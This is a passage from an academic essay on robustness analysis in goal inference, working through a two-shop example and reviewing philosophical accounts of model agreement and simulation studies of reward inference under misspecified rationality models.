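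In the shop example, the substantial assumption is that the agent mostly does what serves its goal. The exponential formula is used largely for tractability, and the assumption that the agent sees both shops is Galilean. Replacing the exponential formula with a flat error rate doesn't change which shop the observer thinks the agent prefers. Dropping the assumption that the agent sees both shops does change it, so the investigator should check whether both were visible to the agent.

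### The overall probability is an average

Suppose the observer takes several rationality models seriously, gives each a prior probability, and assumes that exactly one of them is right. The probability of a goal $R$ given the behaviour $B$ is then

$$P(R \mid B) = \sum_M P(R \mid B, M)\,P(M \mid B)$$

Each product on the right is the probability, given the behaviour, that $M$ is the right model and $R$ is the goal. Since exactly one model is right, adding the products over all models gives the probability, given the behaviour, that $R$ is the goal.

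The weights $P(M \mid B)$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities under the individual models and lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If the attribution is at least 73% probable under every model, it is at least 73% probable overall, even if the observer has no idea which model is right. But agreement cannot raise the overall probability above the highest probability under any single model, so if the attribution is 88% probable under each of two thousand models, it is still 88% probable overall.

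The weights depend on how well each model predicted the behaviour:

$$P(M \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(B \mid M')\,P(M')}$$

Here $P(B \mid M)$ is how probable the behaviour was under $M$ before the observer knew the agent's goal.

The table applies this to one visit to the near shop. Every model in a set has the same prior weight, and each shop again has a 50% chance of being the favourite. The short-sighted agent now enters the near shop 95% of the time, whichever shop is its favourite.

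| Admissible set | Lowest figure for "prefers the near shop" | Highest figure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error, Boltzmann with β = 1, Boltzmann with β = 2 | 73% | 95% | 85% |
| The same three and the short-sighted model | 50% | 95% | 72% |
| The same three and the reverse of each | 5% | 95% | 50% |

In the top row, the individual figures are 95%, 73% and 88%. Each model gave the visit a 50% chance before the observer knew the agent's taste, so the models predicted it equally well. Their weights therefore stay equal, and the overall figure is the plain average.

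Adding the short-sighted model lowers the figure below 77%, the result if all four models had kept equal weights. The short-sighted model provides no information about the agent's taste, but its weight rises from 25% to 39% because it predicted the visit better than the others did, giving it a 95% chance, nearly twice as high as theirs.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem. If the agent keeps entering the near shop, the figure for these four models rises to 76% after three visits and then falls towards 67%. A long unbroken run of near visits fits only agents that enter that shop about 95% of the time. These include all short-sighted agents but only the half of the agents with a 5% error rate that like the near shop, so the short-sighted model ends up with two thirds of the weight.

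All these figures assume that the right model is in the set. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that none of the three models in the top row is right, the guaranteed minimum drops from 73% to 66%, because the attribution could have zero probability under an unlisted model. For the same reason, Orzack and Sober point out that agreement guarantees a result only if one of the models is true.

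### One visit counted three times

The agent's one visit is a single piece of evidence, even when three models agree on what it indicates. The visit favours a preference for the near shop by 19 to 1 under the 5% error model, by 2.7 to 1 under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, and by 7.4 to 1 with $\beta = 2$. Multiplying these odds gives about 382 to 1, or 99.7%, which is higher than any of the three models allows. This figure is wrong because it counts the same visit three times. Three actual visits would justify a figure of 99% across the same three models.

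Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, uses a formula that shows where the multiplication fails. For a hypothesis $H$, its negation $\bar H$ and two results $E_1$ and $E_2$,

$$\frac{P(E_1 E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 E_2 \mid \bar H)} = \frac{S(E_1,E_2 \mid H)}{S(E_1,E_2 \mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \bar H)}$$

$S$ is the factor by which learning one result raises the probability of the other. Plain multiplication leaves out the first fraction on the right, which amounts to assuming it equals 1.

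Let $H$ be the claim that the agent prefers the near shop, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the findings that two of the models favour $H$. Both findings occur exactly when the agent enters the near shop. Averaged over the three models, the probability that it does so is 85.4% if $H$ is true and 14.6% if $H$ is false, so each finding by itself favours $H$ by 5.8 to 1. Once the observer has one finding, the other is certain. $S$ is therefore 1/0.854 under $H$ and 1/0.146 under $\bar H$, and dividing the first by the second gives 1/5.8, which exactly cancels the support from the second finding.

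Dethier concludes that agreement among models should be analyzed in the same way as agreement among experiments, and that models can confirm a hypothesis if their results are varied enough. The shop example is consistent with this, because agreement among three experiments would add just as little if they all relied on the same doubtful instrument reading.

### The argument from coincidence

The idea that agreeing models resemble independent measurements comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. When several independent methods lead to the same result, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that result were not real. Schupbach sets out Wimsatt's arithmetic in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. If $n$ methods each give a wrong result with probability $p$, independently of one another, then all of them are wrong with probability $p^n$. Three such methods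 that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Kuorikoski and colleagues extended this argument to theoretical models. They count methods as independent if, once we know whether the result holds, one method's success doesn't change how likely another's is. The three rationality models fail this condition completely. If the agent prefers the far shop but enters the near one by mistake, all three favour the near shop.

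*Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) later loosened the independence requirement. It requires only the false parts of the models' assumptions to be independent, and counts them as independent if modellers have no prior reason to expect them to affect the result in a similar way. For example, economists who study why firms cluster in certain places need a formula for transport costs. One formula makes the cost proportional to distance, while another assumes that a fraction of the goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Both contain the realistic assumption that longer journeys cost more, so that shared part doesn't have to be independent.

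The exponential formula and the flat error rate seem to be such a pair. Both assume that the better action is more probable, and each adds its own false detail. But the investigator has reason to expect the same ranking from both, because any model in which agents usually enter their favourite shop ranks the two shops the same way. The shared assumption is also less secure than the claim that longer journeys cost more, since habit and temptation can make people regularly choose the worse option. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness helps only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

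Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objects that models are not measuring instruments. Someone who reads 300 pounds on several bathroom scales from different makers should believe it. The person's weight causes every reading, so a weight of 300 pounds explains why the scales agree. Otherwise, several unrelated faults would have had to produce the same number. No such causal process connects fish to the equations that model them. Even if a biocide does increase the prey, this fact doesn't cause several false models to imply it, so it doesn't explain their agreement.

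Goal inference partly escapes this objection, because an agent's goal normally helps to cause the behaviour from which every inference starts. If the rationality models agree on the goal, it doesn't matter which one is used, but they all rely on the same behaviour and would all be wrong if it were misleading. A different kind of behaviour, such as what the agent orders when both shops deliver, would provide a separate check, because a habit of walking to the near shop would not affect the order.

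Harris also argues that models with a common core can't satisfy the original independence condition. Suppose someone knows that a biocide increased the prey but doesn't know why. When one model with negative coupling reproduces the increase, this person has more reason to expect it from the next such model. The condition is more plausible if we assume that the whole Volterra principle is true, rather than only that the prey increased. Even then, most models share other simplifications, which make their results dependent again. And if at most one of two formulas can be adequate, a success with one is a reason to doubt the other.

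### Gains that need no independence

Lehtinen helped write the independence condition, and in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* he concedes that Harris is right about it. But he thinks robustness analysis is beneficial because independence fails. One success makes the next more likely because it raises confidence that the core is responsible for the result, which is what robustness analysis is meant to establish. A modeller can therefore gain a little confidence without independent models.

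The averaging formula seems to leave no room for such a gain because it describes an observer who has already worked out what every model implies. Real investigators often haven't. Suppose that, after seeing the behaviour, an observer considers two models equally probable. One is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, which gives 73%. The other is a complicated simulation of attention and habit that is still running, and the observer thinks it equally likely to give 90% or 10%. For now, the observer should use the simulation's expected result of 50%, which makes the average 62%. The average will rise to 82% if the simulation gives 90%, and fall to 42% if it gives 10%.

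The observer has learned something by finishing the remaining model's calculation, even though the agent has done nothing new. How much the observer has learned depends on that model's weight and on how uncertain its result was. If the model were Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 2$, the observer could have predicted that the result would also favour the near shop, and finishing the calculation would only show by how much.

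As with the fish models, agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions on which the models differ. When the exponential formula and the flat error rate give the same ranking, the ranking doesn't depend on the exact shape of the error curve. It does depend on their shared assumption that better actions are more probable, since reversing that assumption reverses the inferred preference.

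### Ruling out live alternatives

Schupbach's account in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* does not use independence at all. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused the movement, but pollen from other plants moved too. The cause might still have been a sexual drive in all pollen or a vital force in all organic matter. Brown then tried minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence that the movement comes from the fluid itself.

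These experiments were far from independent. Many differed only in what Brown put in the water, and a flaw in his method could have affected all of them. They were useful because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. Schupbach therefore requires that the favoured hypothesis strongly predict the new result and that some rival not yet ruled out strongly predict its absence. As with the shelter for prey, the result adds more support the more seriously the investigator had suspected the rival.

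Applied to goals, this condition explains why trying more values of $\beta$ adds so little. The agent is unlikely to seem to prefer the near shop only because the observer set $\beta$ to 1 instead of 2. Habit is a more plausible explanation. Suppose an agent used to the near shop enters it 99% of the time if it prefers that shop, and still 70% of the time if it prefers the far one. The table adds this model to the original three, again with equal prior weights, and compares a visit to the near shop with a visit to the far one.

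| Rationality model | After a near visit, chance that it prefers the near shop | After a far visit, chance that it prefers the far shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error | 95% | 95% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Habit of using the near shop | 59% | 97% |
| Overall | 76% | 86% |

The two visits are equally good evidence under the original three models, but the far visit is stronger evidence under the habit model, because habit can explain only a visit to the near shop. An investigator who worries about habit should therefore give more weight to a preference that goes against the agent's habit. Here the extra model is worth checking even though it barely changes the overall figure for the far visit, from 85% to 86%, because it shows that the attribution doesn't depend on whether the agent has the habit.

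Sometimes no calculation can rule out a rival explanation. When an agent visits the nearer shop, short-sightedness remains a possible explanation however many other models the investigator tries. Putting both shops in view could rule it out. Brown likewise eliminated rival explanations by making new observations rather than reanalysing the first one.

### Models that cannot all be right

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions. The truth of a result explains why two models agree on it only if both models are also adequate for the question, and not by luck. If their assumptions conflict, an investigator may think that at most one model can be adequate, which rules this explanation out. Or the investigator may think that the conflict makes no difference to the result, in which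 case the models are bound to agree and the second model can't eliminate any rival explanation. Harris concludes that an investigator who is unsure which case holds can't satisfy Schupbach's conditions either.

Boltzmann models with different values of $\beta$ must agree on the ranking, so their agreement on it is indeed uninformative. But the conclusion about the unsure investigator seems too quick. The investigator gives some probability to the hypothesis that the difference between the models is harmless, which predicts that the second model will agree, and some to the hypothesis that the result depends on that difference, which predicts that it won't. This is the contrast that Schupbach asks for, and the observer waiting for the simulation to finish is in the same position.

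Harris also describes a case in which agreement is informative although at most one source can be reliable. A detective questions people in a room, knowing that exactly one of them witnessed a murder. Suppose there are four people and two equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and the others guess. If the first person names suspect 1, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 62.5%. It rises to 75% after two such answers, 87.5% after three and 100% after four. Four matching answers give certainty because one of them must come from the witness, even though the detective never learns which.

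Rationality models are often mutually exclusive, since an agent can't both see the far shop and fail to see it. An investigator who infers the agent's goal under every model in the set and gets the same answer each time doesn't need to know which model is right. This holds only if the set includes the right model, just as the detective's conclusion depends on one of the witnesses having seen the murder. If there is a 20% chance that none of them saw it, four identical answers make suspect 1 only 90% likely to be guilty.

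Dethier discusses a stricter limit, drawn from Houkes and Vaesen, under which agreement can raise our confidence in a result no higher than our confidence that some model in the family is accurate. The detective's limit would be 80%. Dethier notes that this limit isn't quite right, because a result can be true even if none of the models is accurate. The extra 10 points in the example come from the chance that suspect 1 is guilty although nobody saw it.

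### Choosing the admissible set

How much agreement adds depends on which models are in the set, and variety in general is a poor guide to choosing them. Harris points out that two climate models that differ mainly in how they treat clouds may cover more of the important uncertainty than two models with very different structures. Similarly, two Boltzmann models that differ only in whether the agent can see the far shop belong in the set together more than two elaborate models of how people make random slips.

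Observed behaviour can help an investigator choose among models, because models that predict it badly get less weight. But the reversed models predict it as well as the originals do, so the investigator has to exclude them on other grounds.

Natural selection gives good reason to expect successful behaviour, because an animal that regularly acted against its own needs would leave few offspring. Kuorikoski and colleagues make a related argument for the models that economists use, which is that people by and large do pursue their ends, whether deliberately or through selection. But this doesn't exclude the reversed models, because an animal that wants to starve and always does the opposite of what it wants would eat just as well as any other.

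Another reply is that having a goal partly means tending to act on it. Most people who talk about goals would probably accept this definition, and it excludes the reversed models. But it also makes the assumption that agents tend to act on their goals true by definition, rather than something discovered about the agent. The definition doesn't exclude habit, temptation or poor eyesight, since someone can have a goal and still fail to act on it in some situations.

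For these more ordinary failings, the investigator needs evidence other than the behaviour itself, such as the layout of the street, tests of the agent's eyesight, or studies of similar agents whose goals are already known. A model belongs in the set if such evidence makes it a real possibility for this agent in this situation, especially if the model might change the inferred goal.

Investigators can also produce agreement by looking at each model's results and then finding reasons to drop the models that disagree. The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised a similar worry about economists, who may select their assumptions to preserve a favoured theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that rival researchers have an incentive to show that each other's results are fragile. That incentive protects a result only if capable rivals act on it. When nobody else has tried to overturn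 an inference, the investigator should at least fix the set of models before seeing the results and include the models that a critic would choose.

The overall probability also depends on how the investigator divides the weight among the models. If the short-sighted model gets half the weight and the original three models share the other half, one near visit gives a 62% probability that the agent prefers the near shop, instead of the 72% that four equal weights gave. If the investigator instead lists 20 models that assume good eyesight, which average 85% as before, and gives each the same weight as the single short-sighted model, the probability is 82%. It is higher than 72% only because the investigator has listed more versions of the same assumption. It is better to divide the weight first between the possibilities that matter, such as whether or not the agent can see the far shop, and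 then among the variants of each.

An investigator who can't defend any set of weights can still report the lowest and highest figures, since these don't depend on the weights. For the original three models and the short-sighted one, those figures are 50% and 95%. The investigator can also use the model with the lowest figure to decide what to observe next, which in this case is the agent's choice when both shops are in view.

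## Experiments with simulated agents whose goals are known

Testing whether agreement among rationality models goes with accuracy requires knowing the agent's real goal. Chan and colleagues describe a circularity in doing this with people. Experimenters can learn what a person wants only by interpreting the person's choices or statements, so if they misjudge the person's biases, they will get both the inferred goal and the supposed right answer wrong. They also can't choose which biases a participant has, and most people have several.

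In a simulation, a programmer chooses an agent's reward function and rationality model, lets the agent act, and shows the observer only its behaviour. The observer infers the agent's goal from that behaviour using an assumed rationality model. The programmer can test any combination of true and assumed models and measure how far the inferred goal is from the real one. However, simulated agents have only the biases that somebody has already thought of and turned into a formula.

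### Eight biases in small worlds

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

An agent that solves this equation and always takes the best action is optimal. Changing one part of it produces a biased agent.

| Part of the equation | Bias | What the agent does |
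|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann rationality | Takes worse actions some of the time |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats the world as more predictable than it is, or less |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good outcomes too often, or bad ones |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Plays down large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
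| Discounting | Steep discount, fixed horizon or hyperbolic discounting | Neglects the future in one of three ways |

The simulations used 20 randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each. The agent had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the observer saw up to 30 steps of its behaviour. The observer applied Bayes' rule exactly, so every error came from the rationality model rather than the computation.

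The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who considers all 64 reward functions equally likely scores $\ln 64$, or about 4.2, and one who gives the true one 50% scores 0.7. A confident mistake can score worse than ignorance, since an observer who gives the true reward function only 1% scores 4.6.

When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$ but the agent had a different bias, the observer's loss was far higher than with the correct model. It could be higher than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. The type of bias affected the loss much less than whether the observer modelled it correctly. A driving simulation gave the same results.

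One example shows how this goes wrong. On a grid of 25 squares with holes in the ice, a small reward lies near the bottom and a larger one near the top. An agent that looks at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the larger reward, so it goes to the small one. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because otherwise such an agent wouldn't take that path. This is the same mistake as in the example of the shopper who can't see the far shop.

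But the observer doesn't need a perfect model. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but got its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing a steep discount with a fixed horizon was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These results fit the more hopeful part of Hong and colleagues' theorems, and they suggest that an admissible set gains more from one rough model of each kind of bias than from many finely tuned models of the same kind.

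### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

The second, more surprising result is that when the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight biases (all except prospect bias) had at least one strength at which the agent's behaviour revealed more about its goal than optimal behaviour did.

Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and an option worth 1, 2 or 3 points. An optimal agent behaves the same in all three cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the valuable option 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so its mistakes reveal the value. In terms of information, the quantity that matters is

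$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

where $H(\theta)$ measures the observer's uncertainty about the goal before seeing the policy, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the optimal agent the difference is zero, and for the Boltzmann-rational one it is all of $H(\theta)$. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact policy. In practice, telling an option worth 3 points from one worth 4 would take a few hundred choices, because the frequencies are 95% and 98%.

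Systematic biases can reveal a goal in much less time. In the driving simulation, a car had to merge between two slower cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up its speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. One that planned only three steps ahead merged if the weight was low, but drove off the road to overtake if it was high. The observer, who knew the planning horizon, had a log loss of 0.69 with the short-sighted driver, equivalent to putting 50% on the true weight. The loss was 1.38 with the far-sighted driver, no better than guessing at random among the four weights.

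Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The extra information from such behavior is available only to an observer who assumes the right bias, so other models may well fail to support the goal that this information supports. An attribution that fails a robustness test may therefore still be true, and even well supported by the one model that fits the agent.

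### An agent that searches, acts and plans again

Most of these biases change what an agent expects or values, but still let it work out a complete policy. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent with a limited ability to plan. It searches through possible moves until it has used up a randomly drawn budget, which averages 38 positions, and then carries out the most promising partial plan it found. It searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

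The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. Each time the agent acts, the observer extends the plans where necessary and gives less weight to guesses that predicted a different action.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Boltzmann-based inference on four puzzles. Some of the simulated agents were optimal and others followed the replanning model. The Boltzmann method has to compute the value of every action for every goal, which is impractical in large puzzles, so they tried two shortcuts. One sampled positions at random, and the other sampled only positions from the test paths, which an observer watching live could not know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

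| Puzzle (number of possible goals) | Replanning model | Boltzmann, random positions | Boltzmann, positions from the test paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The replanning model beat the first Boltzmann method on three puzzles, but the Boltzmann method's scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty were at chance level because its computation did not finish, so they are not evidence of a bad model of the agent. Once the computation worked, the Boltzmann method ranked the true goal first more often than the replanning model did on every puzzle. Its answers were less certain, though. With the blocks, it gave the true goal an average probability of 45%, compared with 90% under the replanning model.

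The more relevant tests are those in which the agent did not plan as the observer assumed.

| Agent | Doors, keys and gems | Spelling with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as assumed | 73% | 87% |
| Searches 8 positions on average, not 38 | 53% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy fell in most of these cases but stayed well above chance. It rose to 90% in the maze when the agent estimated distances better than the observer assumed, and fell to 43% with the blocks when the agent's estimates were cruder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the method is relatively robust. The figures can't quite show this, because each change to the agent also changed how much its behaviour revealed about its goal. The goal of an agent that hardly plans is hard to infer under any model. Separating this effect from the effect of a wrong model would require running the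 correct model on the same behaviour, as Chan and colleagues did.

Their supplement contains something closer to a robustness analysis, in which they use three models to interpret the same path. These are the replanning model, the Boltzmann model, and one in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with how much longer it is than the best plan. In the maze, each key works only once. An agent that wanted the blue gem used its only key on the first of two doors and got stuck.

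The replanning model identified the blue gem. The Boltzmann model favoured the red one, which was closer, and stopped updating once no gem was within reach. The plan-length model cannot represent a plan that fails, so it eventually gave all three gems the same probability. On a similar path where the agent could still reach the yellow gem, the plan-length model chose yellow. The three models then gave three different goals, which would have been a useful warning, but a majority vote would not have found the correct one.

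In another example, the models agreed but were wrong. The agent again wanted the blue gem, but it picked up one key, walked past a second that it also needed, and opened a door. At this point all three models favoured the yellow gem. When the agent turned back for the second key, the replanning model switched to blue at once, while the other two took much longer. For a while, the attribution "wants the yellow gem" was robust across three quite different models but false, because the agent's behaviour had been misleading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these paths by hand to show striking failures, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

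### Wrong beliefs about the agent's options

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. The store also sells a plainer pack that is cheaper and contains more, but the shopper hasn't noticed it. For any positive $\beta$, a robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will wrongly infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

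Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids with a goal square and patches of lava. The simulated person chose the best route from a list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The researchers measured regret, the reward the person lost because the robot planned with a goal inferred from the wrong list instead of the right one. There were 24 cases of each kind.

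| Was the best route on the person's list? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7.

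In an example of that kind, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included this route but not the rejected one, and every other route on the list was shorter and had less lava. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. When the list also included the rejected route, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it still thought that the person liked long walks.

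The first two rows cancel out, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two conditions hold. The person must choose the same route from either list, and each list must be as likely to be the robot's as the person's. Swapping the lists then turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. The second condition is unlikely to hold for real observers, who probably overlook people's limitations more often than they invent them.

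Their practical advice is to give the robot a long list of options, since the worst errors happen when the list leaves out options that the person rejected. This helps in the lava example but not in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. There, the admissible set must include a model in which the shopper saw only one pack.

### Learning the rationality model from data

An observer could try to learn how the agent plans instead of listing biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They worried about cases like a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

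Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to take a maze and a reward function and output a policy. They then searched for the reward function that would make the network produce a given new policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. In the other, they gave it no true rewards, but first trained it to imitate an optimal agent, on the assumption that the real agent is close to optimal.

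The test used 12 kinds of simulated agent: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. The score was the reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum reward.

| Method | Average over 12 agents | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
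| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned, starting from optimality | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning helps, but that using a network instead of an exact planner does more harm than good. This is true of the six agents without noise. With noise, however, the network that knew some rewards did better than the exact planner in five of six cases and on average.

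The starting assumption was essential. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the inferred goals earned only between −4% and 3% of the maximum reward. Yet one of these versions predicted the agents' moves in new mazes better than any other method. For the optimal agent it got 72% of moves right, while no other method got more than 64%. Its goals earned the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of agent, which suggests that the network had learned to copy behaviour without using the reward, a practical case of the planner that ignores the agent's goals. Choosing rationality models by how well they predict is therefore risky, since the best predictor here had nearly the worst goals.

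Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer reward functions directly from behaviour, without a rationality model. The training data are many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. The method recovered close to the full reward for all 12 agents from the 2019 study. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it finds the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. Acting on this average is the best anyone can do with the same behaviour.

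The method also worked with behaviour that makes no sense as an attempt to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Another arm reached for a point some distance from its goal, and in the extreme case for the goal's mirror image. This behaviour is close to the reversed model, but the network could learn the displacement from labelled examples and correct for it.

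The labels therefore replace the normative assumption that other methods make. Someone must already know what many agents wanted, and the new agent has to come from the same population, with the same mixture of biases. A network trained on overconfident agents is not guaranteed to infer the goals of timid ones correctly. Training also takes many labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, robots made almost no progress on picking and placing. Labels are easy to get in a simulation because the goals are known, but labelling people's behaviour requires already knowing what they want, which is the circularity that simulation was supposed to avoid.

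Other methods learn only part of the model. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how an agent's memory fails, but the observer has to know how the environment works and choose the type of memory model beforehand.

### Whether agreement predicts accuracy

None of these experiments measured whether inferred goals are more often correct when several models agree on them. Chan and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues mainly compared a wrong assumption with the right one. Shah and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied several models to the same behaviour, but compared each model's inferred goals only with the true goals, not with those from the other models. Schwarzer and colleagues added one more method to the same comparison. Kim and colleagues did measure agreement, and found average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 in two tasks between the rewards inferred by two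 methods. However, their players were people, whose true rewards are unknown.

The 2019 scores are also not enough to determine whether models tend to fail in the same way, because that would require cases in which both fixed assumptions failed badly. The averages contain no such case, since at least one of the two assumptions recovered 74% or more of the reward for each of the 12 agents.

Agreement between methods could also accompany accuracy without being evidence for it, because informative behaviour can produce both. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that cared about their own rewards and also, positively or negatively, about those of others. One of their methods assumes a version of Boltzmann rationality for groups, and another assumes only that behaviour is close to it. Errors in inferring how much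 the agents cared about others were measured on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When all the behaviour came from one group of three agents, the first method's error was 0.06 and the second's was 0.35. With the same amount of behaviour spread over four different groups, the errors fell to 0.04 and 0.02. Both methods were then nearly right, so their answers must also have been close to each other, but the improvement came from more varied observations.

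A proper test would use many simulated agents, such as those of Chan and colleagues, with different goals and biases of different kinds and strengths. For each agent, the experimenter would infer the goal under every model in a set chosen beforehand, and record whether the models agree and whether they are right. To see whether agreement helps predict correctness beyond the average probability the models give an attribution, the experimenter should compare attributions with the same average probability. The experimenter should also repeat the test with different sets of models, some varying only $\beta$ and others varying foresight or the list of options.

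The two shops show what such an experiment might find. Suppose 1,000 agents walk down a street where they can all see both shops, and another 1,000 walk down a street where 400 of them can't see the far shop. Whether or not they can see both shops, half the agents prefer the near one and half prefer the far one. Agents that see both enter the one they don't prefer 5% of the time, and those that can't see the far shop always enter the near one. In total, 1,200 agents enter the near shop, and 960 of them, or 80%, prefer it.

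The 5% error model and the two Boltzmann models agree about the goals of all 1,200 agents, so their agreement can't separate correct attributions from mistaken ones. When the short-sighted model is added, all four agree only about the 500 agents on the first street, and 95% of those attributions are correct. The short-sighted model yields no attribution for the 700 agents on the other street, where the other three models' shared attribution is correct 69% of the time. Agreement predicts accuracy here because one of the models includes the bias that some of the agents have. A real experiment should also run some trials without that model, since an investigator studying people can never be sure of having included their actual biases.

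## Evidence from human choices and from people judging others

In studies of people, researchers can't check an inferred goal against the real one, as they can in simulations. They can still test how much the inference depends on the assumed rationality model, and whether ordinary people who watch the same behaviour infer the same goal.

### Two walks past a doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues used stories about people looking for lunch. The neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut branches, and she stops and eats there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids this branch and eats at the café.

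Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she wants. If she wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to the first branch, which is slightly closer, and if she wanted the café, she never got there. Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. It multiplies the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. Someone with a $k$ of 1 per day prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind. A naive agent doesn't expect to change its mind, while a sophisticated agent does and plans around it.

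In an invented example, the first doughnut branch is 5 steps from the start, the second is 6 and the café is 8. Doughnuts are worth 10 points, the café is worth 19, and $k$ is 1 per step. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 19/9, or 2.11, and the first branch has 10/6, or 1.67, so Alice sets off for the café. One step from the second branch, the doughnuts are worth 10/2, or 5, while the café, three steps away, is worth 19/4, or 4.75. Alice is naive and gives in. Beth has the same tastes but predicts that she would give in too. A 10-step detour that passes neither branch gives the café a discounted value of 19/11, or 1.73, slightly more than the first branch's 1.67, so she takes the detour.

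The explanation works only for a narrow range of tastes. With these distances and no random errors, Alice's walk requires the café to be worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as doughnuts. Beth's walk requires a ratio between 1.83 and 2, because above 2 she could walk past the doughnuts without giving in.

Each walk also has explanations that don't involve temptation.

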